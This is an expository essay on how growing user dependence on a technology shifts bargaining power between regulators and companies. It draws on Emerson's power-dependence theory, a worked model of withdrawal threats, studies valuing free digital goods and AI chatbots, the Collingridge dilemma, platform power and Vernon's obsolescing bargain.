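# How User Dependence on a Technology Affects Regulators' Bargaining Power over Time

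## What gives a company or a government bargaining power

Governments regulate search engines, social networks, ride-hailing apps, cloud providers and, more recently, the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Although these rules are legally binding, governments and large companies negotiate over them before a law passes and often for years afterwards, because each side can make the outcome worse for the other. Bargaining power, or leverage, is one side's ability to get terms closer to what it wants because the other side would lose more if they reached no agreement.

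Bargaining power may change as people, firms and public bodies come to rely on a product, but scholars disagree about who gains. Some political scientists hold that a large base of loyal users shields a company from regulation, and they call this influence platform power. By contrast, an older idea from the study of foreign investment, the obsolescing bargain, holds that an investor's bargaining power over its host government shrinks once it has invested. Heavy use may also make both sides more vulnerable and leave the balance roughly where it was.

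### Threats, outside options and dependence

A regulator can fine a company, make a licence conditional on good conduct, or ban the service. The company can comply, challenge the rule in court, lobby to change it, or ask its users to complain to their representatives. It can also withdraw fully, by leaving the country's market, or partially, by switching off only one function there. A withdrawal threat is a warning that the company will do either if the government adopts the rule.

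A government can adopt a rule without a company's consent, but it usually cannot make the company keep serving the country. If talks fail, the government ends up with either no rule or a rule and possibly no service. The company must either operate under a rule it dislikes or give up its earnings in that market. These outcomes are the two sides' outside options, and the side with the better one can more easily refuse to compromise.

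The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the classic account of this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected to calling a person or group "powerful" in general because power exists only over somebody in particular. In his account, A depends more on B when A cares more about something B controls, and less when A can more easily get it elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. For a product, dependence is what users, firms or a state would lose if it disappeared, compared with the next best alternative. Even an app with fifty million users may create little dependence if a good substitute exists and the switching cost (the money, time and risk of moving to another supplier) is low.

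Consumers depend on a service when losing it would disrupt daily life, as it might for a night-shift worker who gets home by ride-hailing app. Businesses depend on it when they need it to sell to their customers. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) describes independent sellers as almost entirely reliant on Amazon or Google's shopping service to reach buyers. The state depends on it when public bodies use it to operate. A tax office that keeps its records on one supplier's cloud servers, for example, may need years to move them, and the government must consider that when it drafts rules for the supplier.

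Companies also have influence that owes little to their products. Instrumental power is influence a company buys or exerts directly, through lobbying, donations and expertise. Amazon spent about $13 million on lobbying in the United States in 2017, up from $2.5 million five years earlier. Structural power comes from officials' fear that a company will cut investment or jobs, and it can work even before anyone makes a threat. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this a "punishing recoil". American cities that competed to host Amazon's new headquarters, for example, had a reason not to antagonise the company.

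Lobbying and the threat to withhold jobs or investment don't explain much about the power of Google or Facebook, according to Culpepper and Thelen. Both firms employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop investing in their own platforms because of a regulation. Politicians fear being blamed for interrupting something voters use every day, and that fear is the source of platform power. Unlike lobbying, platform power requires that a great many people rely on the company's product.

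### A worked example

A simple model needs only four quantities. A rule benefits the country by B, the harm it prevents, and complying costs the company C. The company earns P in that market, and the country would lose D if the service left. The model also assumes that the harm ends if the service leaves, so the country would still gain B. The numbers are invented, and their unit does not matter.

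| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| B, benefit of the rule to the country | 60 | 100 |
| C, cost of the rule to the company | 30 | 30 |
| P, company's earnings in the market | 20 | 200 |
| D, country's loss if the service leaves | 40 | 300 |
| Company's position if it stays and complies (P − C) | −10 | 170 |
| Country's position if the rule passes and the company leaves (B − D) | 20 | −200 |

Early on, the company does better by leaving (30) than by complying (20), so its threat to leave is credible. The government can still ignore the threat. The rule is worth 60 to the country and the service only 40, so the country comes out 20 ahead even if the company leaves.

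Some years later, people depend on the service for work and their social lives. If the company left now, the country would lose 300 and avoid only 100 of harm, so a government that believed the threat to leave would back down. But the government has no good reason to believe it, because the company would give up 200 to avoid a cost of 30.

A threat of full withdrawal therefore stops a rule only if both C is greater than P and D is greater than B. Growth raises D, which helps the company, but also raises P, which hurts it, so the outcome depends largely on which rises first. For example, a free service that has gained users faster than revenue might have B at 70, C at 30, P at 25 and D at 90. The company's threat to leave is credible because C exceeds P, and its departure would leave the country 20 worse off, so the government gives way. A company can threaten to leave more convincingly when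 its product is widely loved and barely profitable than when it is small or very lucrative.

The government's strongest threat, a ban, also weakens as the company grows. A ban would have left the country 20 better off in the early case but would leave it 200 worse off in the later one, so the company can discount the threat. Fines, however, become more useful with growth. A company earning 20 leaves if a fine takes more than that, while a company earning 200 stays and finds it cheaper to comply than to pay any fine above 30.

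The regulator loses its advantage in the later case if the company can withdraw part of its service instead of leaving entirely. Suppose the rule applies to a single function that earns the company little but that users value highly. The company can avoid the rule by switching the function off, which would cost it 5, while complying would cost 30, so its threat to do so is credible. The country would then lose 150 to prevent harm worth 100, so the government gives way, even though leaving entirely would have cost the company more than complying.

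Dependence also gives a company leverage through voters. Users notice the day a service disappears, but the people a rule protects may never learn that it protected them. If officials count users' losses twice, the result in the early case reverses. The loss of 40 counts as 80, which is more than the rule's benefit of 60, so the government drops a rule that would have left the country better off.

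Emerson argued that when two sides depend heavily on each other, the relationship may be balanced, but each side still has power over the other and can do it great harm. As more people use a technology, the company and the government move towards this condition. Both have more to lose, and the outcome depends on whether either can find a way to hurt the other much more than itself.

### What the model leaves out

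Both sides know all the numbers in this example, but real negotiators do not. The company has a much better idea of C and P than the government, so it can exaggerate C and play down P. The government may not know D, and the company may not know it either.

The example also covers only one country and one decision. A company that operates in fifty countries might leave one of them, even at a loss, to discourage the others from copying its rule. A government that gives way once may face the same threat over the next rule. In the example, the rule either passes or fails, but much real bargaining is over delays, exemptions and narrower definitions, which a company's threat can win even if the law passes.

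A legislature facing the loss of one function could also require the company to keep it running as a condition of operating at all, and a company with 200 at stake would probably accept. Rivals may also replace the lost function. Emerson listed four ways for the weaker party to correct an imbalance, and they apply readily here. The country can come to care less about the service or develop other suppliers, both of which lower D. The company may come to value the market more. Governments can also form a coalition, which leaves the company fewer other places to earn money.

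Different parts of a government face different pressures, because ministers stand for election and most agency officials do not. In 2015, Facebook campaigned publicly in India for Free Basics, an app that gave free access to selected websites. Opponents argued that it broke the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, and the regulator that decided the case sided with them. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Why governments fear regulating technology companies*, Pepper Culpepper uses the case to argue that independent regulators can resist popular companies more easily than legislatures can.

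### Measuring dependence

D is the hardest of the four quantities to observe, particularly for free products, which have no price to indicate how much people value them. The best-known way to estimate it comes from a large set of online experiments that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published in 2019. They asked people whether they would give up a product for a fixed period in return for a stated sum, which varied from person to person. The answers give an estimate of willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which someone would go without the product. The median is the sum at which half the users say yes. Some of the choices were hypothetical, but in others the researchers enforced the bargain and paid participants only if they went without the product.

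According to MIT Sloan, the median user wanted $17,530 to do without search engines for a year, $8,414 to do without email and $3,648 to do without digital maps. American Facebook users wanted $40 to $50 to leave the network for a month, and Dutch users wanted €97. All of the about 80,000 participants were online, so the results exclude the roughly 11% of Americans who did not use the internet.

Later work has broadly confirmed the ranking of products, but the amounts have varied considerably. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) offered nearly 40,000 Facebook users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to stay off Facebook, and told them their decision might be carried out. The lowest offer was turned down by 81% and the highest by 24%. The median valuation was $31 a month, with country medians ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. In a separate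 ranking exercise, Google Search came top, above even meeting friends in person. Five of the eight authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research, which enabled them to check whether people really stayed away but is also a reason to want independent confirmation of the result.

Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018), in *How much is social media worth?*, ran real auctions in which participants bid the payment they would need to close their Facebook accounts. The lowest bidder was paid the second-lowest bid, so participants had no reason to overstate their price. The average bid exceeded $1,000 a year in every sample, but the median bids for a full year off Facebook were only $100 to $200, after the researchers removed people who refused to bid or asked for more than $50,000.

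A few heavy users pull the average value that users place on a technology above the median. The average is the better guide to what a country would lose in total, while the median is a better guide to how many voters would be seriously annoyed. A government facing a withdrawal threat would want to know both, and the company will presumably quote the average because it is higher.

Adding up these values may not give anything close to a national total either. The medians for search, email and maps come to almost $30,000 a year, and the method does not check that against a person's income or time. At $40 a month, a year without Facebook would come to $480, yet the 2019 experiments put the price of a year without any social media at $322. Coyle and Nguyen (2023), in *Free Digital Products and Aggregate Economic Measurement*, found the same problem in British surveys of 10,000 people in February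 2020, 1,600 that May and 10,000 in February 2021. The value people gave to social media as a whole did not match the sum of the values they gave to each network.

It is also unclear how to estimate the value of a permanent loss from that of a month's loss. In the British surveys, people typically asked for less than twelve times the monthly sum to go without a product for a year. In one of the American auctions, however, the average bid rose more than sevenfold, from $4.17 for a day to $37.00 for a week, after the researchers subtracted each person's bid for a single hour to allow for the bother of deactivating an account. The median rose less than sevenfold. Going without a product also changes how much people value it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections,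 and found that they valued it less afterwards and reported greater well-being. If that is typical, D is highest on the day a company leaves, and a government able to wait out the first month would find the loss easier to bear.

A deeper objection is that someone who accepts money to leave Instagram imagines leaving alone while all their friends remain, whereas everybody leaves together when a company withdraws from a country. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether this matters with more than 1,000 American college students. Asked about quitting alone for four weeks, active users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. The researchers then asked about a deactivation covering all participating students at the same university, which they promised to carry out if enough signed up. On average,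 users were willing to pay $24 to have everyone, themselves included, off TikTok and $6 to have everyone off Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred that outcome.

The usual measure compares using the product with being the only person who doesn't, while the alternative compares using it with a world where nobody does. The usual measure therefore includes the harm of being left out, which the product itself creates. Under the alternative measure, the value of map apps fell but stayed large and positive, as people don't much mind which ones their friends use. Only about half of the students who started the surveys went on to the deactivation study, so those who took part may dislike social media more than most. Even so, when a social network threatens to leave a country, the country's true loss could be far below the published valuations. Those valuations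 are a safer guide for search or maps.

People would demand a large sum to give up search engines, but that sum reflects their dependence on all search engines, not on Google alone. Companies withdraw one at a time, so a user who loses one search engine can switch to another. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, paid Google users to try Bing, Microsoft's rival search engine. The users' opinion of Bing rose, and many preferred to keep using it.

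AI chatbots show the same distinction. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered American users one sum each, between $1 and $500, to give up all such tools for a month. They modelled the chance that a person accepts an offer of p dollars as a logistic function of α + β ln p. The median value is then exp(−α/β), and they calculated the average as the area under the curve of refusals up to $500. Between July 2025 and March 2026 the average rose from $98 to $124.50 and the median from about $3.40 to $11.40. About 12% of users refused even $500, so the average is probably too low. Multiplied by the number of users, it implies a benefit of $172 billion a year. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the total to $183 billion. The increase came from new users, as the value per user had fallen slightly since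 March.

Consumers worldwide, by contrast, paid an estimated $14.2 billion for these tools in 2025. D therefore looks very large relative to P in the model, which would make a threat to leave credible. But the revenue figure omits sales to businesses, so the companies have more to lose than it implies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued access, and they suggest this may mean that the average user could swap one for another. If so, a country would lose most of the $183 billion only if all the suppliers left together, and much less if one left alone.

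## The case that companies gain leverage as use spreads

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology becomes harder to control as its use spreads. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, he argued, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and they rarely do. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and once the need is obvious, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". He called this the dilemma of control, and most writers now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

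The car was one of Collingridge's main examples, and the philosopher Marvin Croy summarises it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the harm from lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Decades later these effects were obvious, but they had become very difficult to address.

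### Why a technology hardens

Collingridge called this hardening entrenchment. Other technologies develop around a successful one until they all depend on each other, so changing one means changing many. For example, a city that has located its housing, shops and hospitals on the assumption that people drive cannot restrict driving without moving or replacing much else. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track.

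According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, later writers have mostly neglected other obstacles to control that Collingridge found. Competing firms and countries race to perfect the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. Experts tied to a technology come to defend it dogmatically. Size is also an obstacle. Collingridge studied high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, all of which had long lead times, large units and heavy capital costs. These features may make a technology cheaper to run, but also make mistakes slow and costly to correct. A ride-hailing app has few of them, so his case studies are an imperfect guide to software.

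He also described how a technology can create the demand that seems to justify it. Energy planners who fear shortages assume generous growth in demand and build power stations to match. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so the forecast appears to have been right. The supplier's own expansion thus helps create this kind of dependence.

Entrenchment is also political. By the time a technology's risks are clear, people with an interest in its survival obstruct efforts to control it, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. This makes the dilemma more like a theory of bargaining power, because a company facing a new rule has allies it lacked when it was small.

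### Increasing returns and lock-in

Economists reached a similar conclusion by studying increasing returns, where each additional user makes a product more valuable to the next. In 1989 W. Brian Arthur published a model of two new technologies competing for users. In a version with invented numbers, newcomers arrive in random order, and half prefer technology A and half prefer technology B. Each newcomer values getting their favourite at 10, and each existing user of a technology adds 1 to its value for whoever joins next.

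At first, users choose whichever technology they prefer, A or B, so A's lead over B rises and falls by chance. Once A is 11 users ahead, every later user chooses A, even those who prefer B. One technology or the other is certain to gain such a lead eventually. Arthur called this lock-in. Early accidents determine which technology wins, and it may be the worse of the two.

The cost of reversing the outcome grows as A's lead widens. When A is 11 users ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it. When A is 100 ahead, the subsidy would have to be just over 90. A government can therefore steer the market cheaply at the start, but if it waits until it knows which technology is better, it may no longer be able to afford to.

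Arthur's users are locked into a technology, which may not belong to one company. Email is about as locked in as a technology can be, but no single company could threaten to take it away. Companies gain leverage from increasing returns when they own what everyone has converged on, as Facebook owns its network.

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is even more prone to increasing returns than markets. A group that wins an early advantage can use public authority to extend it, for example by getting favourable rules passed. Other people then make plans and investments that rely on those rules. In markets, competition puts some pressure on bad arrangements, but that pressure is weaker in politics, where elected officials often look no further than the next election and constitutions are designed to make laws hard to change. If Pierson is right, a company that delays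 a rule for five years gains more than five years of freedom, because its customers, workers and suppliers will by then have adapted to the absence of the rule, and many of them will want to keep things that way.

### How far the dilemma supports the view

Entrenchment can raise what the company would lose by leaving (P in the worked example) as well as what the country would lose (D), so a higher cost of change does not automatically favour the company. Collingridge asked whether society could control technology at all, and he did not separate these effects. Liebert and Schmidt add that he was vague about what counts as "early" and "late", and that he pictured control as something outsiders do to a technology, with little role for the people who develop it.

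Croy objects that ignorance comes in degrees. Nobody could foresee the consequences of the car in 1908, but by 1990 people could forecast the consequences of the electric car much better, because they had decades of experience with cars. Governments often learn enough about a technology to act before it is too late.

The record since 1980 is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have done remarkably well at limiting pollution and accidents, even though regulation often lags behind. Governments cleaned up cars even after allowing millions of dirty ones onto the roads. Advocates of control often lose at first, then find it easier to win as the harm grows and the technology for reducing it improves.

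Those rules made cars cleaner without requiring people to stop driving. Collingridge's leading example therefore fits the narrower claim that widespread use protects a technology much more from rules that would take it away than from rules that would improve it.

### The theory of platform power

Collingridge explained why change becomes expensive, but not why an elected politician would side with a particular company. Culpepper and Thelen offer an explanation. In their account, the company must first become large enough to matter to a great many people, which very few do, though it need not be a monopoly. It must also deal with its users directly. Railways were essential to the nineteenth-century economy, but today's platforms have more direct contact with people, through phones they carry all day.

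Over time users come to rely on the service in their daily routines, and politicians then avoid considering policies that would take it away from their voters. Culpepper and Thelen liken this to what political theorists call the second face of power, the ability to keep a question off the agenda. They describe the deference as "largely automatic", so companies don't need to lobby for it.

Scholars usually look for business power in cases where a company defeats the public's wishes. They would miss platform power this way, because the company gets an outcome that the public also wants.

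Thelen has argued that platform companies got ahead of regulators by creating new markets and growing large in them before anyone had written rules. She and the legal scholar Sabeel Rahman have also stressed the role of investors who will fund years of losses so that a company can reach that size. Such a company passes through a period when many people rely on it but it earns little. In the worked example, this is when a threat to leave is most dangerous for a government.

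Amazon benefited from a 1992 Supreme Court decision that was poorly suited to online retail. It allowed American states to collect sales tax only from retailers with a physical presence there, so Amazon could sell across much of the country without collecting it. Large states did not seriously try to change this until the financial crisis left them short of money, and by then Amazon had the size and resources to fight them.

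### Why users resent electricity companies and defend platforms

People depend on electricity far more than on any app, yet electricity companies are among the most closely regulated businesses. Culpepper and Thelen argue that nobody loves their electricity company, and that customers with only one supplier fear high prices and want the state to keep it in check. Politicians who regulate the company therefore have consumers on their side.

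Culpepper and Thelen think a company gains unusual political strength when people both depend on it and feel affection for it, as they do with Amazon. Neither is enough alone, since buyers depended on U.S. Steel without any affection for it, and people love Lego but could live without it. Platforms seem to free people from older annoyances, such as expensive taxis or a trip to the shops, so users see regulation as a threat to something they have gained.

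They add that platforms feel liberating "at least at this stage in their development". A company that has driven out its rivals can raise prices or let its service get worse. Its users might then depend on it more than ever but like it less, and it would start to resemble an electricity company. The theory therefore predicts that a company's leverage rises with use only as long as users feel they are getting a good deal.

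### Why platforms seek public fights

Large companies normally prefer to deal with regulators or courts, where expertise matters a great deal and few voters pay attention. Culpepper and Thelen expect platform companies to be more willing to fight in public because these companies think they are popular enough to win. Uber, for instance, added a tab to its app that let riders send objections to city governments.

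When California passed a law in 2011 requiring online retailers to collect sales tax, Amazon spent millions of dollars campaigning for a referendum to overturn it. It called off the campaign after legislators agreed to delay collection for a year. This shows that a company can win time with a public campaign, but it is weak evidence for platform power in particular. The campaign's slogan was "More Jobs Not Taxes", and an Amazon vice-president talked about investment and unemployment, which are classic themes of structural power.

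Facebook's unsuccessful campaign for Free Basics in India fits the theory better, because the company appealed to the people who would use the service. It spent $45 million on the campaign, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked in a newspaper article, "Who could possibly be against this?" The telecoms regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll".

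Popularity also helps a company only where its users can vote. Uber's riders tend to live in the city that regulates it, but Airbnb's guests come from elsewhere. In New York, hotel unions, hotel owners, tenants and affordable housing campaigners united against Airbnb, and the company could not find enough local voters to oppose them. In Europe, Airbnb took its case to the European Commission, because Europe as a whole has many more people looking for cheap rooms than Barcelona or Berlin does. The Commission then issued interpretations of European law that allowed platforms to withhold data from cities.

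### How strong the evidence is

Culpepper and Thelen call their article "primarily conceptual" and say that platform power is too recent for them to test their propositions systematically. They cite three sets of polling figures to support the claim that users like and trust platforms.

The polling firm YouGov's global brand ranking for 2018 put Google, YouTube, WhatsApp, Facebook and Amazon, which belonged to three companies, in five of the top six places. In the Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, 74% of people in 2018 trusted technology businesses to do what is right, and no other industry scored above 62%. However, the technology category includes more than platforms, and an industry's high score is weak evidence of trust in any one company.

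The third set of figures bears most directly on regulation. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults thought technology companies should take steps to restrict false information online, even if that limited freedom of information, while only 39% thought the government should. Culpepper and Thelen read this as a preference for letting companies regulate themselves. But the question was about who should restrict speech, and Americans have long objected to the government doing that. Someone could oppose government censorship and still want strict rules on privacy or competition.

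None of these polls measures how politicians behave. According to the theory, legislators avoid proposing certain laws because they fear their voters, but a law nobody proposes leaves no record. Its absence might equally be due to lobbying or a sincere belief that the law was a bad idea. A better test would compare companies with similar lobbying budgets and very different levels of user reliance, or follow one company's treatment as its user base grew. Culpepper and Thelen do neither, and they chose their cases to illustrate the argument.

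The cases also include several defeats for platforms. These defeats support the theory only if it can predict when a company will lose.

### When users change sides

Culpepper and Thelen expect public support for platforms to collapse when an issue sets users' interests directly against the company's, or when it leads people to think as citizens and not as consumers. They compare platforms to the European Union, which for decades had broad but rather inattentive public approval. That approval left leaders free to make deals until the Maastricht Treaty, which set up the move to the euro, brought Europe into national arguments about taxes and spending.

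Experiments suggest that such a shift in outlook can change opinions. In a study in Japan by the political scientists Megumi Naoi and Ikuo Kume, prompting people to think of themselves as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9%. In Denmark, unions framed Uber's arrival as an issue of tax evasion and welfare state funding, and won. But users who share the blame for a problem may prefer to ignore it. Amazon's fast, cheap deliveries rely on harsh working conditions, and Culpepper and Thelen doubt that its customers will campaign against those conditions.

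The clearest example of a sudden change is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Parliament was well into drafting it by 2013, and companies were lobbying hard while the public paid little attention. Then Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed that the United States and Britain had been collecting data from the servers of companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple. The leading newspapers in the five largest European countries immediately increased their coverage of internet privacy. Users began to see the companies as partners in surveillance, and their anger helped to strengthen the law considerably.

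The sequence supports the theory, since the bill and the lobbying were already there and then public attention changed. It is only one case, but it also suggests that a scandal helps regulation most when somebody already has a draft ready.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal followed in 2018, when the public learned that a political data firm had misused the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. In a poll that April, 56% of American adults named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, and Google was second at 5%. California then passed a sweeping privacy law, which went "from draft to law in one week" with support from both parties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Cambridge Analytica, a Redux* points out that the bill mentions the scandal by name.

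The scandal was only one reason legislators moved so quickly. They also faced the prospect of a ballot measure on privacy and rushed to pass a law before voters could decide the matter themselves. Because of the measure, California might get new privacy rules even if legislators did nothing, so they had less to gain by deferring to Facebook.

Facebook lost political protection without becoming much less useful to the people who relied on it. In 2019 the Blavatnik School of Government described its financial success as unwavering, even after the US Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion. Culpepper and Thelen had predicted that platforms that lose consumers' confidence would lose regulatory battles whatever happened to their market share. If they are right, a measure of dependence such as the valuations in the previous section cannot by itself predict a company's leverage. A country might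 lose just as much if Facebook left after the scandal as before, even though its politicians had become far less afraid of driving the company out.

As use spreads, a company gains defenders, but it also risks larger scandals of this kind. A firm with a few thousand users cannot leak the data of tens of millions of people, and newspapers would have little reason to write about it if something went wrong.

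Culpepper and Thelen doubted that public anger would last, and observed after the Snowden affair that consumers "have short memories". They looked to courts and competition authorities for lasting control. Culpepper has since given more weight to public anger. In *Weathering the billionaire backlash*, published in Spear's, he writes that Facebook and Zuckerberg are still suffering from the damage Cambridge Analytica did to their reputation.

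### Later research on public opinion

Culpepper developed the point about scandals with the political scientist Taeku Lee in *Billionaire Backlash* (2026). In a discussion with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, they argued that scandals can often mobilise the public to overcome the power of big business. According to a review in Prospect, they first noticed the pattern while studying the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the crash of 2008. Scandals turn vague opinions into outrage, which gives determined officials a chance to pass laws that would normally fail. One such official was Viviane Reding, the European commissioner who proposed the GDPR.

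Culpepper and Lee describe the "comfortable capture of government by large corporations" as normal, with lobbying as the main obstacle to regulation. Culpepper and Thelen's theory of platform power instead emphasizes users' loyalty. Banks benefit from capture even though few of their customers feel much loyalty to them. If a scandal weakens banks and platforms similarly, users' loyalty may explain less of the platforms' power than Culpepper and Thelen supposed.

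There is also some evidence against the theory that people judge regulation mainly by its effect on their own convenience and spending. The political scientists Brutger and Pond tested how economic, moral and democratic concerns affect support for antitrust law, which limits the power of dominant firms. They found that the public did not respond to the prospect of lower consumer prices. However, a price cut some years away may feel less real than the loss of an app today.

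Many users also say they want more regulation. In a survey of 3,219 American adults by the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, 60% supported more government regulation of online platforms. The survey also found that 61% wanted the government to require interoperability, which would let people on different services communicate with each other or move between them. Interoperability would make switching easier, so users seem willing to support a rule that would reduce their dependence on any single company.

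Defenders of the theory can reply that people give up nothing by answering a survey this way. Caleb Watney, then at a free-market think tank, argues in the R Street Institute's *Most People Don't Like Giving Big Tech More Power* that people like the idea of breaking up large companies until they realise it could disrupt services they enjoy. He thinks spending is a better guide to their views than surveys. Research on privacy gives him some support, since people who say they value it often give it up for a slightly lower price.

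Culpepper and Thelen admit that their picture of consumers who dislike regulation is a simplification, and that users may welcome rules on competition or data that leave the service running. Watney's argument applies mainly to proposals that would disrupt a service. A company that wants its users to defend it therefore has a strong incentive to present every rule as a threat to the service, even one that would only change how it handles their data.

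## The case that governments gain with time, and the case that neither side does

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, started from what a company would lose by leaving, whereas the theory of platform power starts from what its users would lose. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book on multinational companies, he argued that a foreign investor in a mine or an oilfield has a stronger bargaining position than the government before it invests and loses that advantage afterwards. He called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms become obsolete once the company has spent its money.

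### How a bargain obsolesces

Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, and the host country usually lacks the capital and skill to extract the ore itself. The government therefore offers generous terms, such as low taxes. Once the company has dug the mine and built a railway to the coast, it cannot take them elsewhere. Local engineers learn the business, and the government begins to think it could manage without the company.

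A project's success also changes how people see its original terms. Vernon pointed out that a project looks far less risky once it is making money. Profits that had seemed a fair reward for the risk now look excessive, and "the government feels justified in demanding more out of the project".

Suppose a mine costs 400 to build and will then earn 1,000 over its life. The company could invest its 400 elsewhere and break even, while the country cannot build the mine alone, so neither gains anything without a deal. The mine earns 600 more than it costs, and if the two sides split that equally, the company receives 700 (its 400 back plus 300) and the country receives 300.

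After construction, the company can't recover the 400 it invested. The country could seize the mine and earn 500 by running it less efficiently, while the company would get nothing. Reaching a new deal is now worth only 500 more than failing to reach one. An equal split of that 500 gives the country 750 and the company 250, so the company loses 150 on its investment. If local engineers improve until the country could earn 800 alone, the company's share falls to 100.

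In Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, each side gets what it would have without a deal, plus a share of whatever the deal adds. Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2024), in *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining*, use this method to analyse talks between multinationals and states. As an example of pressure on a company after it has entered a country, they cite the attempt to renegotiate the terms of the Dabhol power station in India, which the American energy company Enron had built.

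Copper mining in Chile followed Vernon's sequence closely. Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, ran the country's largest mines for much of the twentieth century. Chile gradually raised their taxes, took majority stakes in the late 1960s, and nationalised the mines in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad and received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and received nothing at the time. This comparison comes from a study by the political scientist Theodore Moran, which Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) summarise in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*.

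Both companies lost their mines, so both bargains obsolesced. Kennecott did better because taking its property without payment would have hurt others whom Chile did not want to offend.

Foreign oil companies in Canada kept more of their bargaining power, partly because drilling rigs, unlike mines, can be moved across a border. When the government introduced its National Energy Program in the 1980s, the companies moved rigs out of the country, cancelled new investments and enlisted the American government's help, and they defeated the programme.

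### Why the pattern often failed outside mining and oil

Manufacturers generally did better than miners. Their investments were smaller and easier to move, and they could keep offering the host country new technology it could not easily copy. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that manufacturers' bargains, particularly in high technology, did not shift in the host country's favor over time.

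In Mexico, by contrast, foreign car makers gained bargaining power over time, according to a 1979 study by Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe. The government had the most power before the companies entered, because they wanted access to Mexican buyers. Once they were established, local suppliers and dealers came to rely on them, and the government hoped to get more technology from them. Their power grew even though the state could have seized their factories.

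Eden and her co-authors concluded that Vernon had described a special case, and they proposed a broader political bargaining model. They kept his focus on each side's goals, resources and constraints but dropped his assumptions that the important bargain takes place at entry and that it always shifts towards the government. In their model, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over taxes, standards and other policies that affect a whole industry. A resource gives its owner power only to the extent that the other side wants it and cannot get it elsewhere.

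Earlier deals constrain later ones, because a government negotiating with a newcomer has to consider what it has promised the incumbents. In Canada, for example, the three big American car makers had become insiders with privileged access before Asian manufacturers arrived. The newcomers disturbed that arrangement, and both groups then competed for favourable treatment.

The broader model fits more cases than Vernon's, but it is harder to prove wrong because it doesn't predict which way power will shift, whereas Vernon's does. It predicts only that the side with more power will come closer to its goals, and power depends on many factors that researchers can weigh differently after the event.

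### Did investment treaties end the pattern?

Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'?*, argued that Vernon's two-party model was out of date. He described bargaining on two levels. Governments first negotiate rules with each other on how they will treat foreign investors, either directly or through bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Each company then negotiates with its host government within those rules. A host that has signed a treaty protecting investors has less freedom to rewrite terms after a company has built something.

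*Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?* (Wint, 2005) cites a United Nations finding that 95% of changes in countries' investment policies between 1991 and 2002 were in a liberal direction, meaning friendlier to investors. But a country can welcome new investors while demanding more from those already there, so the figure does not settle whether governments gain bargaining power after companies invest.

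Vernon expected the calm to end. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, reports that Vernon's last book, published in 1998, still expected governments to ask companies, "What have you done for me lately?" Vernon thought investment treaties promised little and that governments could easily breach them. In 2007 Venezuela ordered foreign oil companies to transfer assets and shares to the state, although it had signed such treaties. Garcia Sanchez (2016), in *The Hydrocarbon Industry's Challenge to International Investment Law*, argues that treaties rarely deter developing countries that depend on oil and gas from such actions. A treaty can help a company win compensation afterwards, but this added cost may not stop a government from breaking a deal when oil revenue is large enough.

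### What carries over to software

A search engine can serve a country without building anything there. If a government seized Google's local office, it would get office equipment but not a search engine. In the mining example, the country's power came largely from being able to run the mine itself for a payoff of 500. With software, that payoff is close to zero unless a rival can take over the users.

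The company still has a lot to lose. Developing software is expensive, but serving one more country usually costs little, so most of the revenue a company gives up by leaving would have been profit. As that revenue grows, a threat to leave becomes less credible, even though the company has no mine to abandon. This is the strongest part of Vernon's argument when applied to software, and it favours large countries. Bhaumik and colleagues note that the car maker Daimler has few comparable alternatives to the American and Chinese markets. China used this position to require foreign investors to share technology and work with local partners. A small country could not expect a software company to accept similar terms.

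Some technology companies also have physical assets at risk. A cloud provider cannot move a data centre building, and it needs the host country's electricity, land and permits for as long as the centre operates. But it can move the servers or stop replacing them, so a data centre is easier to withdraw from than a mine and harder to withdraw than a drilling rig.

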